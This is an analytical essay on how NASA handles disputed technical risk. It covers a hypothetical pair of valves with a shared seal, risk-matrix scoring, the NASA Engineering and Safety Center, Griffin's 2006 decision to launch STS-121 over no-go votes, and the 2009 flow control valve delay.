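A NASA-owned capsule is due to carry four astronauts in ten days. After each engine burn, at least one of two valves must close, or the capsule will leak so much propellant that it cannot return safely. Both valves have the same kind of rubber seal, which swells when exposed to the propellant. In 300 ground tests of single valves, the valve failed to close three times. Everyone therefore estimates a 1 in 100 chance that a given valve will fail during the mission, and agrees that the crew would die if both failed.

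The program treats the two failures as independent, so it multiplies 1/100 by 1/100 and gets 1 in 10,000. The program's chief engineer points out that whatever makes one seal swell will probably affect the other. The engineering team estimates that if one valve has stuck, the chance that the other also sticks is 1 in 5. Multiplying 1/100 by 1/5 gives 1 in 500, which is 20 times the program's figure.

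| Likelihood per mission | Consequence 1 (minor) | 2 | 3 | 4 (loss of mission) | 5 (loss of crew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: above 1 in 10 | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| 4: up to 1 in 10 | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 3: up to 1 in 100 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | **High (engineering)** |
| 2: up to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium | **Medium (program)** |
| 1: up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

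Suppose the program manager may accept a medium risk but must take a high one to the head of the mission directorate. The label then affects both who hears about the problem and how serious it sounds.

The two sides disagree about whether the second valve's chance of sticking, once the first has stuck, is above or below 1 in 10. The grid doesn't show this, but the label depends on it because the score changes from 2 to 3 at 1 in 1,000. The engineers could test it by soaking pairs of valves in propellant until one of each pair sticks and then trying the other. If the true chance were 1 in 10, 29 successes in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 29 is about 0.047). So 29 successes would be fairly good evidence for a medium score, but the tests would take six weeks.

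A center engineering standard requires that no single cause be able to disable both valves, so the program also needs a waiver. The chief engineer refuses the waiver and will not concur that the risk is acceptable. The safety officer must make a separate judgment, and the medical authority is involved if leaking propellant could reach the cabin.

1. The program manager and the chief engineer write their joint memorandum. They agree on the test results, the shared seal and the consequence. They disagree about whether the failures are independent, and they attach both calculations. Meanwhile the manager continues preparing the rocket at risk.
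2. The memorandum goes to the head of the mission directorate and the center's engineering director. The directorate head wants to fly, because the capsule has already made two uncrewed flights without a leak. The engineering director replies that two successes would be very likely even if the engineers were right, and backs the refusal.
3. The chief engineer at headquarters also backs it. Since May 2026 that person has been the associate administrator as well, so there is nobody left between this dispute and the Administrator.
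4. The Administrator can wait for the tests, order a different seal for one of the valves, or overrule the technical side and fly.

If the Administrator decides to fly, the chief engineer who objected and the people above that engineer must receive the reasons. The program manager must still accept the risk, and the crew or their representatives must consent. The consent rule doesn't specify which figures the crew must see, but they should see both estimates, since agreeing to a risk of 1 in 10,000 is different from agreeing to a risk of 1 in 500.

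Waiting also has drawbacks, because the delay could affect other missions and the tests might show that the program was right all along. But waiting the six weeks would answer the one question on which the score depends, and I think most administrators would find it hard to explain afterward why they had not waited.

### Where the procedure can fail

These rules were already in force when Starliner flew in 2024. An internal review and a NASA advisory panel both later criticized how the agency made decisions about that flight, SpacePolicyOnline reported in *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*. The procedure may look complete, but an objection can get lost at several points.

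**Late objections.** In the valve case, the chief engineer objects ten days before launch to a seal chosen years earlier. By then six weeks of testing seems very hard to justify, although the same tests would have caused almost no disruption during development. Sometimes nobody is to blame because the worrying data arrive late, as they did for Columbia's booster rings. But the permission to proceed at risk makes the problem worse. Every day of work during a dispute makes a refusal more disruptive, so a manager can win partly by continuing. It would help to record when anyone first noticed a problem and when the technical authority first heard of it. Long gaps between those dates on several problems would suggest that programs are bringing in the authority too late.

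It is much easier to disagree and then support the decision than to raise a formal dissent. A formal dissenter has to ask for the process by name and write a memorandum with the person they are opposing, and managers two levels up learn of the dispute. NASA forbids retribution, but the engineers on Columbia's assessment team were afraid of ridicule, which is harder to prohibit.

The handbook also requires a clear and sound rationale, and rules out "vague or unyielding opposition". This rule protects managers from people who object to everything, but it could have excluded Columbia's engineers, who wanted pictures because they did not know how bad the damage was. An organization that adopts the rule should add that missing evidence is reason enough to dissent, as long as the dissenter can name the evidence and explain how it might change the decision.

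A low number of formal dissents may mean that people are settling their differences early, or that they have decided dissenting isn't worth it. Asking engineers privately about the last objection they dropped, and why, would probably reveal more than the count.

**Scoring a risk down.** The program in the valve case had an honest argument for its score, but a manager who wanted to avoid escalation could get the same result by rating the consequence lower or splitting the hazard. If the crew might be able to close a third valve by hand, the program could call the likely result a lost mission instead of a lost crew, and the risk would then be medium even with the engineers' likelihood. The program could also score a leak on the way out and a leak on the way home separately. At 1 in 1,000 each, both would score as medium, although together they make up the same 1 in 500 that scored as high.

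A program that controls a risk's score can decide whether its superiors hear about that risk, even though it has no power over the technical authority's vote. It can keep the score low without falsifying a number, by using the lower of two disputed scores or by scoring hazards that share a cause separately. The best defense is to send superiors the higher score, with the assumption that explains the difference, and to add up the risks from hazards that share a cause.

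The chief engineer who serves as a program's engineering authority also leads its engineering work, including design, development and operations, and so may have to judge their own design. In the valve case, the chief engineer may have approved the shared seal, and would then have to admit a mistake to object to it. The program manager must also agree to the chief engineer's appointment, which makes it harder for a center to appoint someone the manager expects to be difficult.

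NASA has reasons for this arrangement, since the person who leads the engineering knows the hardware better than an occasional visitor and can often fix a problem before it needs a waiver. As a safeguard, an independent specialist in the technology must concur when the engineering authority wants to relax a technical requirement that the program derived for itself. The safety authority provides another view, though it may rely on the same engineers for its data. For a risk that could kill the crew, it seems worth adding a reviewer who had no part in the design and whose appointment the manager cannot influence.

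The CAIB wanted the technical authority to have no responsibility for cost or schedule, but NASA now expects the people who hold it to help programs make decisions that "properly balance technical merit, cost, schedule, and safety". The governance handbook also encourages faster decisions, or greater "decision velocity", and calls for programs to reduce their requirements to the minimum needed for safety and success. These are reasonable aims for an agency that has sometimes been very slow. But an engineer who spends most of the year helping a program stay on schedule must then disregard the schedule when deciding whether to concur, and late objections are the hardest to make on technical merits alone.

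## Paying for a second opinion: the NASA Engineering and Safety Center

In the valve case, the chief engineer based the refusal on an estimate, and six weeks of tests could have removed much of the guesswork. A program manager ten days from launch has little reason to pay for such tests. NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, was in a worse position in January 2003, because the only analysis he had of the foam strike on Columbia came from the shuttle program itself.

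Ralph Roe, the first director of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), told Federal News Network that a critic had complained there was "no there there" in the safety organization. The critic meant that it lacked the experts and resources to give the shuttle program a second opinion on a problem as difficult as the foam. Administrator Sean O'Keefe told Roe to do something about it. NASA announced the NESC in July 2003, a month before the CAIB published its report.

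### A resource, not an authority

The NESC can test hardware, build its own computer models and tell senior managers what it found, but program managers remain responsible for safety and can decide against its advice. Unlike a technical authority, it owns no requirements, so programs can depart from a requirement without its agreement. It works on robotic spacecraft and aircraft as well as crewed vehicles.

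The difference was less clear at first. O'Keefe promised that the center would have the authority for "direct operational influence on any agency mission", SpaceNews reported. The management plan that NASA (2003) adopted that November gave NESC engineers nonvoting seats on programs' technical boards, and gave the center's director a nonvoting seat at flight readiness reviews for selected programs. They could ask a board to act, but the plan also allowed the NESC to raise problems that a program had to resolve before passing a chosen milestone, and to issue a "Stop Work" notice over a critical safety issue. Neither restriction could end until the NESC agreed.

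On paper, that is close to a veto, but in practice the center has mainly been an adviser. When it disagreed with the shuttle program in 2007, it made a recommendation and two of its engineers dissented, but the program went ahead with its plans. Michael Gilbert, one of the center's original members, says in *A Look Back*, NASA's account of the center's first 15 years, that "it's not that the NESC has the final say". He sees its job as making sure the people with the final say know the risks. He notes that the managers who made the final launch decisions for Challenger and Columbia did not know about technical disagreements lower down.

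### From request to report

Anyone at NASA can ask the NESC for an assessment. Requests come from program managers, center engineers, safety staff and senior officials, and the 2003 plan included a website for anonymous requests. The NESC also has its own chief engineers at the centers, who attend program reviews and suggest problems to look into. It can start an assessment without a request, even of a problem no program is studying.

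A review board chaired by the director decides which requests to accept. It scores each one on the same kind of five-by-five grid that programs use, with a checklist of questions to catch less obvious risks. The checklist matters because the grid, here as in the programs, can underrate a risk that the scorers misjudge. Before Columbia, most people would have scored foam as unlikely to cause serious harm, and a request to study it might have ranked near the bottom.

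Once a request is accepted, a *principal engineer* usually assembles a team from several disciplines. A problem within one discipline goes to that discipline's leader, a role now held by the Technical Fellows. The team writes a plan with a completion date, briefs the program, does tests and analysis, and takes interim results to the review board for criticism. It then briefs the program again and writes a report. The director must approve the report before it goes to whoever requested the work. Under the 2003 plan, results also went to the safety chief and the chief engineer.

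The NESC calls its approach an institutionalized "tiger team", according to a 2006 NASA briefing. Most team members keep their ordinary jobs and join when needed. According to NASA's anniversary report (2023), 73 percent of the people on call came from NASA, 21 percent from industry, 4 percent from universities, and the rest from other government bodies and consultancies.

Each team is supposed to look for dissenting opinions and record in its report how it dealt with them. NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions About the NESC* describes a review board of about 35 members that met weekly to vote on major decisions and documented alternative views when it could not reach consensus. A program manager who receives a report can therefore see whether the experts agreed, which was hard to tell from the summaries of Columbia's foam analysis.

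The 2003 plan sensibly lets the NESC work directly for a program that wants help more than a second opinion, provided the program pays and a different team reviews the result. NASA wanted such cases to be extremely rare.

### Money, people and a long queue

| | At the start | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $45 million, reported in 2004 | No separate figure in the summary tables of the 2026 budget request |
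| People to draw on | About 250 expected in 2003 | About 1,100 in 2023 |
| Assessments | First four released in May 2004 | More than 1,200 by 2023, with over 160 requests in progress |

The total works out to about 60 assessments a year, but the jobs vary widely. The center has advised Chile on the capsule used to rescue 33 trapped miners, helped the US road safety regulator study sudden acceleration in cars, and spent three years measuring how fighter pilots breathe. The count is a better measure of demand for the center's work than of how often that work changed a decision.

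The NESC has a fixed budget, and by 2023 its director, Tim Wilson, was spending much of his day deciding which requests to fund. Missions in flight came first, and he held lower-priority work, such as improving an engineering discipline's methods, until the next fiscal year. This is reasonable triage, but it delays the work most likely to find a problem before a program is under pressure to meet a launch date.

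The White House then proposed cutting the budget line for "Agency Technical Authority" by nearly two thirds, from $196.1 million in 2024 to $69.6 million in 2026, according to NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). As part of this cut, NASA planned to "significantly reduce and restructure" the NESC and its software-checking program, Beard reported in The Dominion Post. Congress provided $3.0 billion for 2026 for the larger account that contains the line, against a request of $2.1 billion, but the White House again asked for less, $2.0 billion, for 2027, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. These totals do not show the NESC's share. The center was still publishing technical bulletins in the autumn of 2026.

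The center also depends on NASA having engineers to lend, because most of its experts come from inside the agency. It can therefore lose capacity even if its own budget isn't cut. NASA cut its civil service by 4,000 people, or nearly 22 percent, in 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). NASA announced plans to resume hiring in February 2026.

### From the safety office to the chief engineer

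The NESC's money has always come from outside the programs, as the warrant holders' service pool did, but the office controlling that money has changed. In 2003 O'Connor's safety office funded the center and set its policy. The chief engineer could also set policy if O'Connor agreed. The director of Langley Research Center in Virginia, where the NESC has its main office, oversaw the work. By about 2008 the money came through the chief engineer's office, and NASA's 2023 organization chart puts the NESC under that office.

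The original arrangement let O'Connor order an analysis from people outside the shuttle program without the chief engineer's permission, an ability safety staff had badly lacked. It also made the NESC useful for checking NASA's engineering departments as well as its program managers.

Because the NESC now answers to the chief engineer, a worried team has a short route to an official who takes part in launch decisions. But the engineers who hold technical authority answer to the same person, so if they have approved a bad design, the second opinion comes from their own side of the agency. Safety staff can still ask for an assessment, though they no longer control the budget that pays for it. The check was therefore more independent when the safety office funded it, but the current arrangement probably makes it easier to turn a finding into an objection.

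Since May 2026 the chief engineer has also been the associate administrator, so the person who oversees the NESC may have a stake in the schedules of the programs it examines. An organization copying the design could let its safety office commission a set amount of work each year without anyone else's approval.

### Tests that several programs could use

Rockets discard empty stages and the fairings that protect their payloads. Many use *frangible joints*, which hold two sections together until an explosive charge breaks them apart without scattering debris. The Commercial Crew Program asked the NESC whether it could rely on these joints when people were aboard.

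From 2013 to 2019 the NESC ran more than 140 tests on various joint designs to see how their features and environmental conditions affected separation. The tests produced over 100 million lines of data, which engineers used to check computer models against real joints, identify the most important design features, and estimate reliability. The commercial program could then judge the joints on firmer evidence, and NASA built on the results when it assessed the Space Launch System rocket, the Orion capsule and its uncrewed launches. A single program would have had little reason to pay for all this testing, because much of the benefit went to other programs.

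A later NESC assessment found an error in how engineers predicted the life of pressure tanks that have a metal liner inside a composite wrapping. Before a tank is used, technicians pressurize it so strongly that the liner is left in compression afterward, which helps it withstand ordinary use. Engineers analyzed this first cycle separately from the ordinary cycles that followed. The team found that cracks in the liner stayed open during compression, so each ordinary cycle made them grow more than the analysis predicted. Some tanks would therefore have a shorter safe life than engineers thought.

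The team supplied corrections to NASGRO, the software used for these predictions, so programs could benefit from the corrected method without asking the NESC for anything. Wilson named both projects among the center's three most important assessments. He is not a neutral judge, and NASA's account does not identify a tank or joint that a program withdrew because of either project. The tank work still shows why independent funding is valuable, since program managers are unlikely to look for reasons that hardware might fail sooner once it has passed its analysis.

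### Three wing panels on Discovery

In October 2007 the shuttle Discovery was about to carry Node 2, the same station section whose launch date had preoccupied NASA before the Columbia accident. The protective coating on three of the carbon panels along the front edges of its wings was no longer bonded as firmly to the carbon underneath. If the coating came off, hot gas could burn through the wing during re-entry.

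The engineers responsible for the wings had concluded in August, based on test data and past experience with the panels, that Discovery could fly as it was. The NESC also examined test data, including results from thermography, which detects hidden flaws by measuring how heat moves through a material. It concluded that the data did not support the presumed cause of the weakened coating. Without knowing the cause, engineers could not predict how the damage would develop or how dangerous it was, Spaceflight Now reported. The NESC recommended replacing all three panels.

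Technicians could not do that on the launch pad. They would have had to move Discovery back indoors, and The New York Times' *Despite Concerns NASA Will Launch Shuttle as Scheduled* (2007) reports that this would have delayed the flight by 60 days.

According to Spaceflight Now, NASA had just split its flight readiness review into a program meeting and a headquarters meeting, partly to make it easier for engineers and middle managers to speak up. The panels came up at both meetings, and two NESC engineers dissented through the chief engineer. But *FRR approve October 23 launch date for STS-120* (Bergin, 2007) reports that their concerns carried less weight once it emerged that the NESC had used thermography data from another orbiter, Endeavour. Managers approved the launch for 23 October.

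Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager, gave two main reasons for flying. The meaning of the new test results was uncertain, and astronauts could now inspect the heat shield in orbit and repair some kinds of damage. He also said it was not certain that there was a real problem. This argument is uncomfortably close to the one used to turn down the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia. The NESC was saying that nobody knew enough to judge the danger, and Hale treated that lack of knowledge as a reason to fly.

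The decision was still much better informed than the one in 2003. Senior managers heard the objection before launch from people who had done their own analysis, and the managers had a real technical reason to question the data. The crew also had options that Columbia's crew did not. Discovery returned safely, but one safe return cannot show who was right about the coating. Although NASA rejected the NESC's recommendation, the center's work on the problem led to better ways of inspecting panels for hidden damage.

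### Using the advice in time

The NESC's recommendation reached the shuttle program's readiness review less than two weeks before launch. It would have been easier to follow in August, before Discovery was on the pad. Separate funding can pay for a test, but it can't ensure that the results arrive while they are still easy to act on. The center tries to avoid such delays by keeping engineers close to programs' daily work, so that they already know the hardware when something goes wrong.

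That closeness took time. Wilson remembers having to "elbow our way to the table" because programs feared delays, and managers disliked lending their best people to the new center. Programs now invite the NESC in, and he thinks its more collaborative approach makes them more likely to follow its recommendations. But a center that wants to be invited back may soften an unwelcome finding. The NESC gets some protection from building its own models alongside a program's, as it does for spacecraft entry and landing, because a team with separate calculations can at least notice when the program's answer is wrong.

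Giving the NESC a veto would make it harder to ignore, but might also make programs reluctant to share tentative concerns. It would be better for the NESC to provide evidence to someone else who has the power to refuse approval. In the valve case, the NESC could pay for the soaking tests while the chief engineer withheld the waiver until the results came in. The program could not then avoid the question by refusing to fund the tests, and the people running them would not have to decide whether to launch.

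Without that pairing, an organization should at least require managers to answer each recommendation in writing before they take an irreversible step. Even then, it can rarely use the second opinion it pays for if most advice arrives after the last practical chance to change the hardware.

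## Launching over a no-go vote in 2006, and waiting in 2009

The chief engineer and the safety chief are supposed to be harder to ignore than the NESC, because NASA needs their agreement to accept a risk. In June 2006 both voted against launching Discovery on STS-121, the second flight after the loss of Columbia, and Administrator Michael Griffin launched it anyway. Less than three years later, NASA kept the same orbiter on the ground over doubts about a small valve until engineers had better evidence.

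### Foam that NASA could not yet replace

On the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam broke off a *PAL ramp*, a long wind deflector on the external tank, but hit nothing. NASA already considered these ramps a hazard and had planned to remove them over about two years. After the flight, shuttle program manager Wayne Hale decided to remove them before the next launch, which took about 35 pounds of foam off the tank. *Reducing risk by reducing foam* (Harwood, 2006) reports that Hale decided this before anyone had shown that the parts behind the ramps could withstand the airflow. Months of tests and calculations then showed that they could.

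That left the *ice-frost ramps*, which are blocks of foam over the 37 metal brackets that hold pipes and a cable tray to the tank. The foam keeps ice from forming on the brackets. The largest piece NASA had seen come off a ramp weighed about a tenth of a pound, but analysis suggested that twice as much could break away. Engineers had dissected a tank that NASA had filled twice in 2005 and found cracks where technicians had applied thick foam on top of other foam. They could not explain why more of this cracked foam had not come off in flight.

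When NASA tested a new ramp design in a wind tunnel, a large chunk blew off. The old design shed only a little foam under similar conditions. That spring, Griffin, Hale and other senior managers therefore decided to fly the old ramps while engineers worked on another redesign. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor opposed that decision too.

Hale's main argument came from flight testing. Removing the PAL ramps was the largest aerodynamic change in the shuttle's history, and he wanted to see how it worked in flight before making another major change. At a briefing on 31 May, transcribed in NASA's *Space Shuttle Program Update on STS-121* (2006), a reporter pointed out that NASA had also kept flying while it worked on a foam problem in 2002, and had then lost Columbia. The two cases were similar, but in 2002 the program had classified the foam loss less seriously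 than usual, whereas Hale put the ice-frost ramps at the top of his list of risks and added cameras and sensors to watch the tank.

### What "probable" meant

The shuttle program rated each hazard by severity and likelihood. Foam from the ramps could destroy an orbiter, so the severity was *catastrophic*, and the dispute was about likelihood. According to the definitions quoted in *NASA balancing the risk matrix* (Bergin, 2006), engineers expected a *probable* event to happen in the life of the program, while an *infrequent* event could happen and the controls against it had significant limitations. The program could accept a catastrophic hazard if it was rated infrequent, but a probable rating made the shuttle unfit to fly.

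The chair of the board for shuttle-wide hazards recommended a rating of "infrequent". Johnson's engineering directorate refused to concur. It argued that the ramps shed foam on every flight, sometimes in pieces several times heavier than the orbiter's tiles could withstand, and that nothing controlled when the foam came off. It estimated about a 1 in 100 chance of damage beyond what the tiles could take. Kennedy's technical authority, a regular member of the board, was absent from the poll.

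A safety panel at Marshall found a problem with the tank's debris requirement. According to Bergin's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread*, the tank project worked to a limit of 0.08 pounds, which described what the manufacturing process could achieve. The panel thought the safe limit might be nearer 0.004 pounds, though nobody had fully defined it, so a tank could meet all its requirements and still destroy an orbiter. Griffin's division of labor relied on the technical authority to certify that the requirements would support safe operation. The panel warned that the debris limit did not, and said the flight needed a waiver.

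Hale wanted to fly, but he supported the worse rating over "infrequent", which would have drawn less scrutiny. He said the worse rating meant the risk was too high for a program manager to accept alone, so the agency's leaders had to decide.

The engineers and Griffin may have disagreed partly because they had different periods in mind. Harwood (2006), in *Mission management team 'go' for Saturday launch*, explains "probable/catastrophic" as a 50-50 chance of disaster over 100 flights, or about 1 in 145 per flight. In an earlier story, *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* (Harwood, 2006), he applied the label to the program's 17 remaining flights. An even chance over 17 flights means a risk of about 1 in 25 per flight. Johnson's estimate of 1 in 100 per flight gives a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster over 100 flights but only 16 percent over 17. The engineers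 could therefore call the event probable while Griffin, who was thinking about the remaining flights, said it was not. An organization that uses such labels should define the period they cover.

### Two signatures with handwritten notes

The flight readiness review took place at Kennedy on 16 and 17 June, with about 250 people filling the room. Bill Gerstenmaier, who headed space operations, polled the board at the end. Everyone voted go except O'Connor and Scolese. The tank project voted go on the condition that NASA redesign the ramps as soon as it could.

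The Certificate of Flight Readiness contained the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". Scolese and O'Connor both crossed them out and wrote their own statements. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reproduces both. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", but added that he would not appeal because the crew could take refuge on the space station. O'Connor wrote that he was "no go based on loss of vehicle risk (ice frost ramps)", but that he would not appeal Griffin's acceptance of the risk and did "concur with proceeding with mission".

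The notes puzzled reporters, and both men explained themselves over the following days. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (O'Connor and Scolese, 2006), they said NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight, but that the crew could return safely and the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open". On 21 June O'Connor said his vote was "no go. Period". He thought the risk was just barely unacceptable for the program, but that an Administrator who understood it could accept it (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* adds that he voted no partly to make sure the decision reached Griffin.

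Opinion below the two chiefs was divided. A combined propulsion office for Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall called the risk unacceptable. Gerstenmaier said it would be wrong to describe the dispute as engineers against managers, because engineers disagreed among themselves.

On 26 June Charles Camarda, who headed engineering at Johnson, told colleagues that he had lost his job and was moving to the NESC. He had praised colleagues for voicing their doubts about the flight, according to AP's *Shuttle Crew in Florida for Launch* (2006). Camarda said publicly that he supported the engineering position, but that Johnson's director, Mike Coats, had reassigned him because they disagreed about management style (Camarda, in *Statement to the Press*). His account is evidence against the idea that he was punished for dissenting. But the timing was bad for an agency trying to convince its engineers that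 they could object safely. They had no way to check the explanation, and some may have concluded that dissent had lost him his job.

### Griffin's reasons

Griffin defended the decision at a press briefing right after the review. In the transcript from NASA (2006), his argument has five main premises:

- Foam from the tank would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit.
- If inspection showed serious damage, the crew could wait on the space station.
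- Another shuttle, or Russian Soyuz capsules, could bring them home.
- The shuttle would retire in 2010, so NASA had about four years to finish the station.
- Waiting now would crowd too many flights into the last year or two.

The first is well supported. Columbia reached orbit after a much heavier strike, and foam damage becomes deadly during re-entry. Unlike in 2003, the crew and ground staff would look for damage. But Griffin called NASA's repair methods rudimentary, and O'Connor doubted that astronauts could always repair a bad hole well enough to land.

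As a refuge, the station could support the combined crew for about 82 days, limited by oxygen. NASA expected to have the shuttle Atlantis ready for a rescue by 21 August, 51 days after the planned launch on 1 July, which left about a month for delays if the station's own equipment kept working. Griffin admitted that without the refuge and rescue options he would have had to think harder about putting a crew aboard.

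The premise that the crew could be rescued is weaker. Atlantis would fly the rescue with the same ice-frost ramps, because NASA could not replace them in time, and managers would have to approve its launch just after those ramps had crippled Discovery. The risks to the two shuttles share a cause, like two valves with the same seal. Soyuz capsules would avoid the foam problem, although O'Connor spoke of using them in combination with a shuttle. Griffin overstated his case when he said he was accepting a risk to the program and not to the crew, because a damaged orbiter would put the crew in a long emergency and expose a second crew to the dangers of a launch. Still, people would die only if several things went wrong, so the ramps probably added little to the other dangers of a shuttle flight.

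The 2010 date constrained Griffin because the President's budget had no money for shuttle flights after that. But the White House and Congress could change the date, and the last shuttle flew in July 2011.

Griffin's worry about later schedule pressure was sensible. Sixteen flights in four years meant four a year. Gerstenmaier hoped to have new ramps ready by the end of 2006, and waiting for them would have left about three and a half years, or between four and five flights a year. That pace is busier but not obviously dangerous, although another failed redesign could have caused a much longer delay. But any delay adds pressure later, so Griffin's argument favors launching almost every time. It needs a limit, such as a level of risk above which the schedule is not considered.

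"We are playing the odds," Griffin said on the eve of the first launch attempt, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "NASA Chief Betting on Safe Shuttle Liftoff". Some people in the inspector general's office suggested in e-mails that he might be giving in to schedule pressure. He replied that every human activity has a schedule. John Logsdon, a space policy expert, called the decision "rather courageous", because caution would have been easier.

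### Small on one flight, large over sixteen

If each flight has the same probability *p* of ending in disaster, and the flights are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an illustrative risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance over 16 flights is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15 percent.

| Risk per flight | 2 flights | 8 flights | 16 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
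| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 145 | 1.4% | 5.4% | 10.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 1 in 75 | 2.6% | 10.2% | 19.3% |

The Los Angeles Times put the chance that foam from the ramps would seriously damage the orbiter at 1 in 75. The number of flights mattered as much as the risk on each one. Doering's (2006) slides for the review, *STS-121 Flight Readiness Review*, record that NASA had closed the foam anomalies from these ramps only provisionally, for two flights. Hale, however, thought a final redesign might be six or eight tanks away, with a partial fix on the third or fourth tank. Griffin wanted to fly the old ramps only a few times. A 2 percent chance of losing an orbiter is easier to defend than a 15 percent chance, so the decision depended on NASA actually stopping after a few flights. After the bipod foam, nobody could assume that it would, and an approval that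 expires after a set number of flights is a good safeguard.

Losing another orbiter could also have left the station unfinished, because Griffin said he would then look for a way to shut the shuttle program down. By flying, he accepted a small chance of immediately losing the ability to finish the station, in exchange for a better chance of finishing it on time. For two or three flights, a reasonable person could choose either way.

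Griffin also argued that the shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and that they had caused neither of its two fatal accidents. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the ramps had carried a 1 in 100 risk on every flight, the chance of no loss from them in 114 flights would have been 0.99^114, or about 32 percent. Hale had warned reporters in May that the program used to assume areas that had never lost foam were safe, and that this was not a good way to fly. Removing the PAL ramps had also changed the airflow over the tank, although engineers expected no harmful effect on the ice-frost ramps.

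### A safe landing, and two readings of the decision

After weather delays, Discovery lifted off on 4 July and landed safely on the 17th. As with the wing panels, the safe landing is almost no evidence of who was right, since the chance of a safe return would be 99 percent if the risk were 1 in 100 and 99.9 percent if it were 1 in 1,000. Pictures showing how much foam came off, and when, were far more useful, and NASA had put new cameras on the boosters partly to get them.

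In a later article, Griffin used the flight as an example of good governance. He wrote that the program decided to launch, the technical side appealed, and the dispute came to him because people at lower levels could not agree. This reading has merit, because several things happened that had not happened with the foam in 2002. The objectors thought for themselves, stated their objections in writing and kept their posts. Griffin gave his reasons in public and invited people to find flaws in them. Hale, who remembered reviews where people voiced their doubts only in the hallway, was struck by how many now spoke up.

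At the briefing, however, Griffin described the authority as much weaker. He said that the engineering and safety organizations were obliged to say exactly what they thought, "but all of that is advice". If NASA launched only when everybody agreed, he added, it would not need an Administrator. That is a fair objection to giving everyone a veto, but the CAIB had asked for an authority over requirements, and an official has much less than that if the Administrator treats a refusal as advice.

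On either reading, the appeal also had a flaw. O'Connor explained that a dissent normally leads to another review at a higher level, but Griffin attended the first review and accepted the risk there, so nobody held a second. He had already helped choose the old ramps that spring, and according to a slide from the first day of the review, senior management had accepted the risk for a limited number of flights. O'Connor and Scolese were in effect appealing to someone who had already taken a side. An organization that wants a meaningful appeal should make sure that whoever hears it took no part in the earlier decision. If that is impossible, it should at least hold a separate hearing where the objectors can answer the final case for going ahead.

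In 2006 the authority's votes made the risk public and helped send the decision to Griffin, but could not stop the launch. This was an easier test of the authority than it could have been, because both men agreed that the risk to the crew was acceptable and neither wanted to appeal. John Shannon, who chaired the Mission Management Team, thought their position had been misunderstood, because NASA had asked them to vote only on their own areas. Such narrow votes are useful if someone else is responsible for the whole decision. If the two men had also considered the station's schedule, Griffin would have heard the program's argument again instead of theirs.

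### The valve that broke in 2008

On 14 November 2008, one of the shuttle Endeavour's three hydrogen flow control valves began letting too much gas through during launch. These valves keep the hydrogen in the external tank at the right pressure. The other two compensated, and the flight went well, but a later inspection found that a fragment had broken off the faulty valve's *poppet*, the plug that moves up and down to regulate the flow. Discovery was next to fly, on mission STS-119.

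Engineers were surprised to learn that hydrogen rushing over the valve could make it vibrate, much as blowing across the top of a bottle makes a sound, and that the vibration could slowly crack the metal (Harwood, 2009, *Shuttle Discovery's launch delayed at least one week*). They had thought the valve worked in gentle conditions. A larger fragment, or one that hit the pipe at a different angle, might puncture it and release hydrogen near the engines.

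Replacing the valves did not solve the problem. Only 12 flight-certified valves existed, nobody had made more in years, and NASA had closed the facility that tested them. Technicians could find small cracks under a microscope only if they polished the poppet first, but polishing invalidated its flight certification. *Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), NASA's account of the episode, follows the problem through three readiness reviews.

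At the first, on 3 February 2009, Steve Altemus, who had replaced Camarda as head of engineering at Johnson, reported that his engineers could not say how likely another break was and still needed to know what a loose fragment would do. NASA postponed the launch planned for 12 February, and three test sites began firing fragments into pipes and plates.

The second review, on 20 February, lasted more than 13 hours. Bergin (2009) reports in *STS-119* that the shuttle program recommended accepting the risk and flying with the installed valves. But some of the analysis was still arriving during the meeting, and a chart of safety margins had entries marked "to be determined". Then an engineer named Gene Grush got a phone call from Stennis, one of the test sites, and told the room that the team there had used fragments that were too soft, so its reassuring results no longer represented a worst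 case.

Near the end, Gerstenmaier described what a delay would mean for the station and for later flights. Some participants took this as pressure to approve the launch, while others thought it was useful context. He gave the groups 40 minutes to confer and then polled them. The engineering and safety organizations said they did not have an adequate case for flying, and some center directors agreed. Gerstenmaier and Shannon, by then the shuttle's program manager, were in the minority in favoring a launch, according to *Shuttle launch put on hold* (Harwood, 2009). NASA did not set a launch date.

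The answer was an *eddy-current* probe, which finds cracks by sensing how they disturb small electric currents in metal. Engineers had at first dismissed this method because the available probe head seemed too large for the valve. Charles Bryson, an engineer at Marshall, tried it anyway and found that it could detect flaws without polishing. He and specialists from Johnson developed this into a consistent inspection technique. Other work suggested that small cracks grew slowly, so a valve that passed inspection was unlikely to fail within one flight. NASA screened the three replacement valves in Discovery, as Bergin (2009) describes in *PRCB boosts FRR opportunity to approve March launch for STS-119*.

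The third review, on 6 March, approved the launch. O'Connor said that people now understood both the problem and the limits of their knowledge. An unrelated hydrogen leak delayed the launch one last time, and Discovery flew safely on 15 March.

### Why the second answer was different

The most important difference was the type of danger. In 2006, foam could cripple an orbiter but leave its crew time to reach the station. In 2009, a valve fragment could cause an explosion or shut down an engine during ascent, before the crew could take refuge in orbit. Griffin's reasons for flying would not have applied to the valve, so the two decisions could differ even if NASA's attitude to dissent had not changed.

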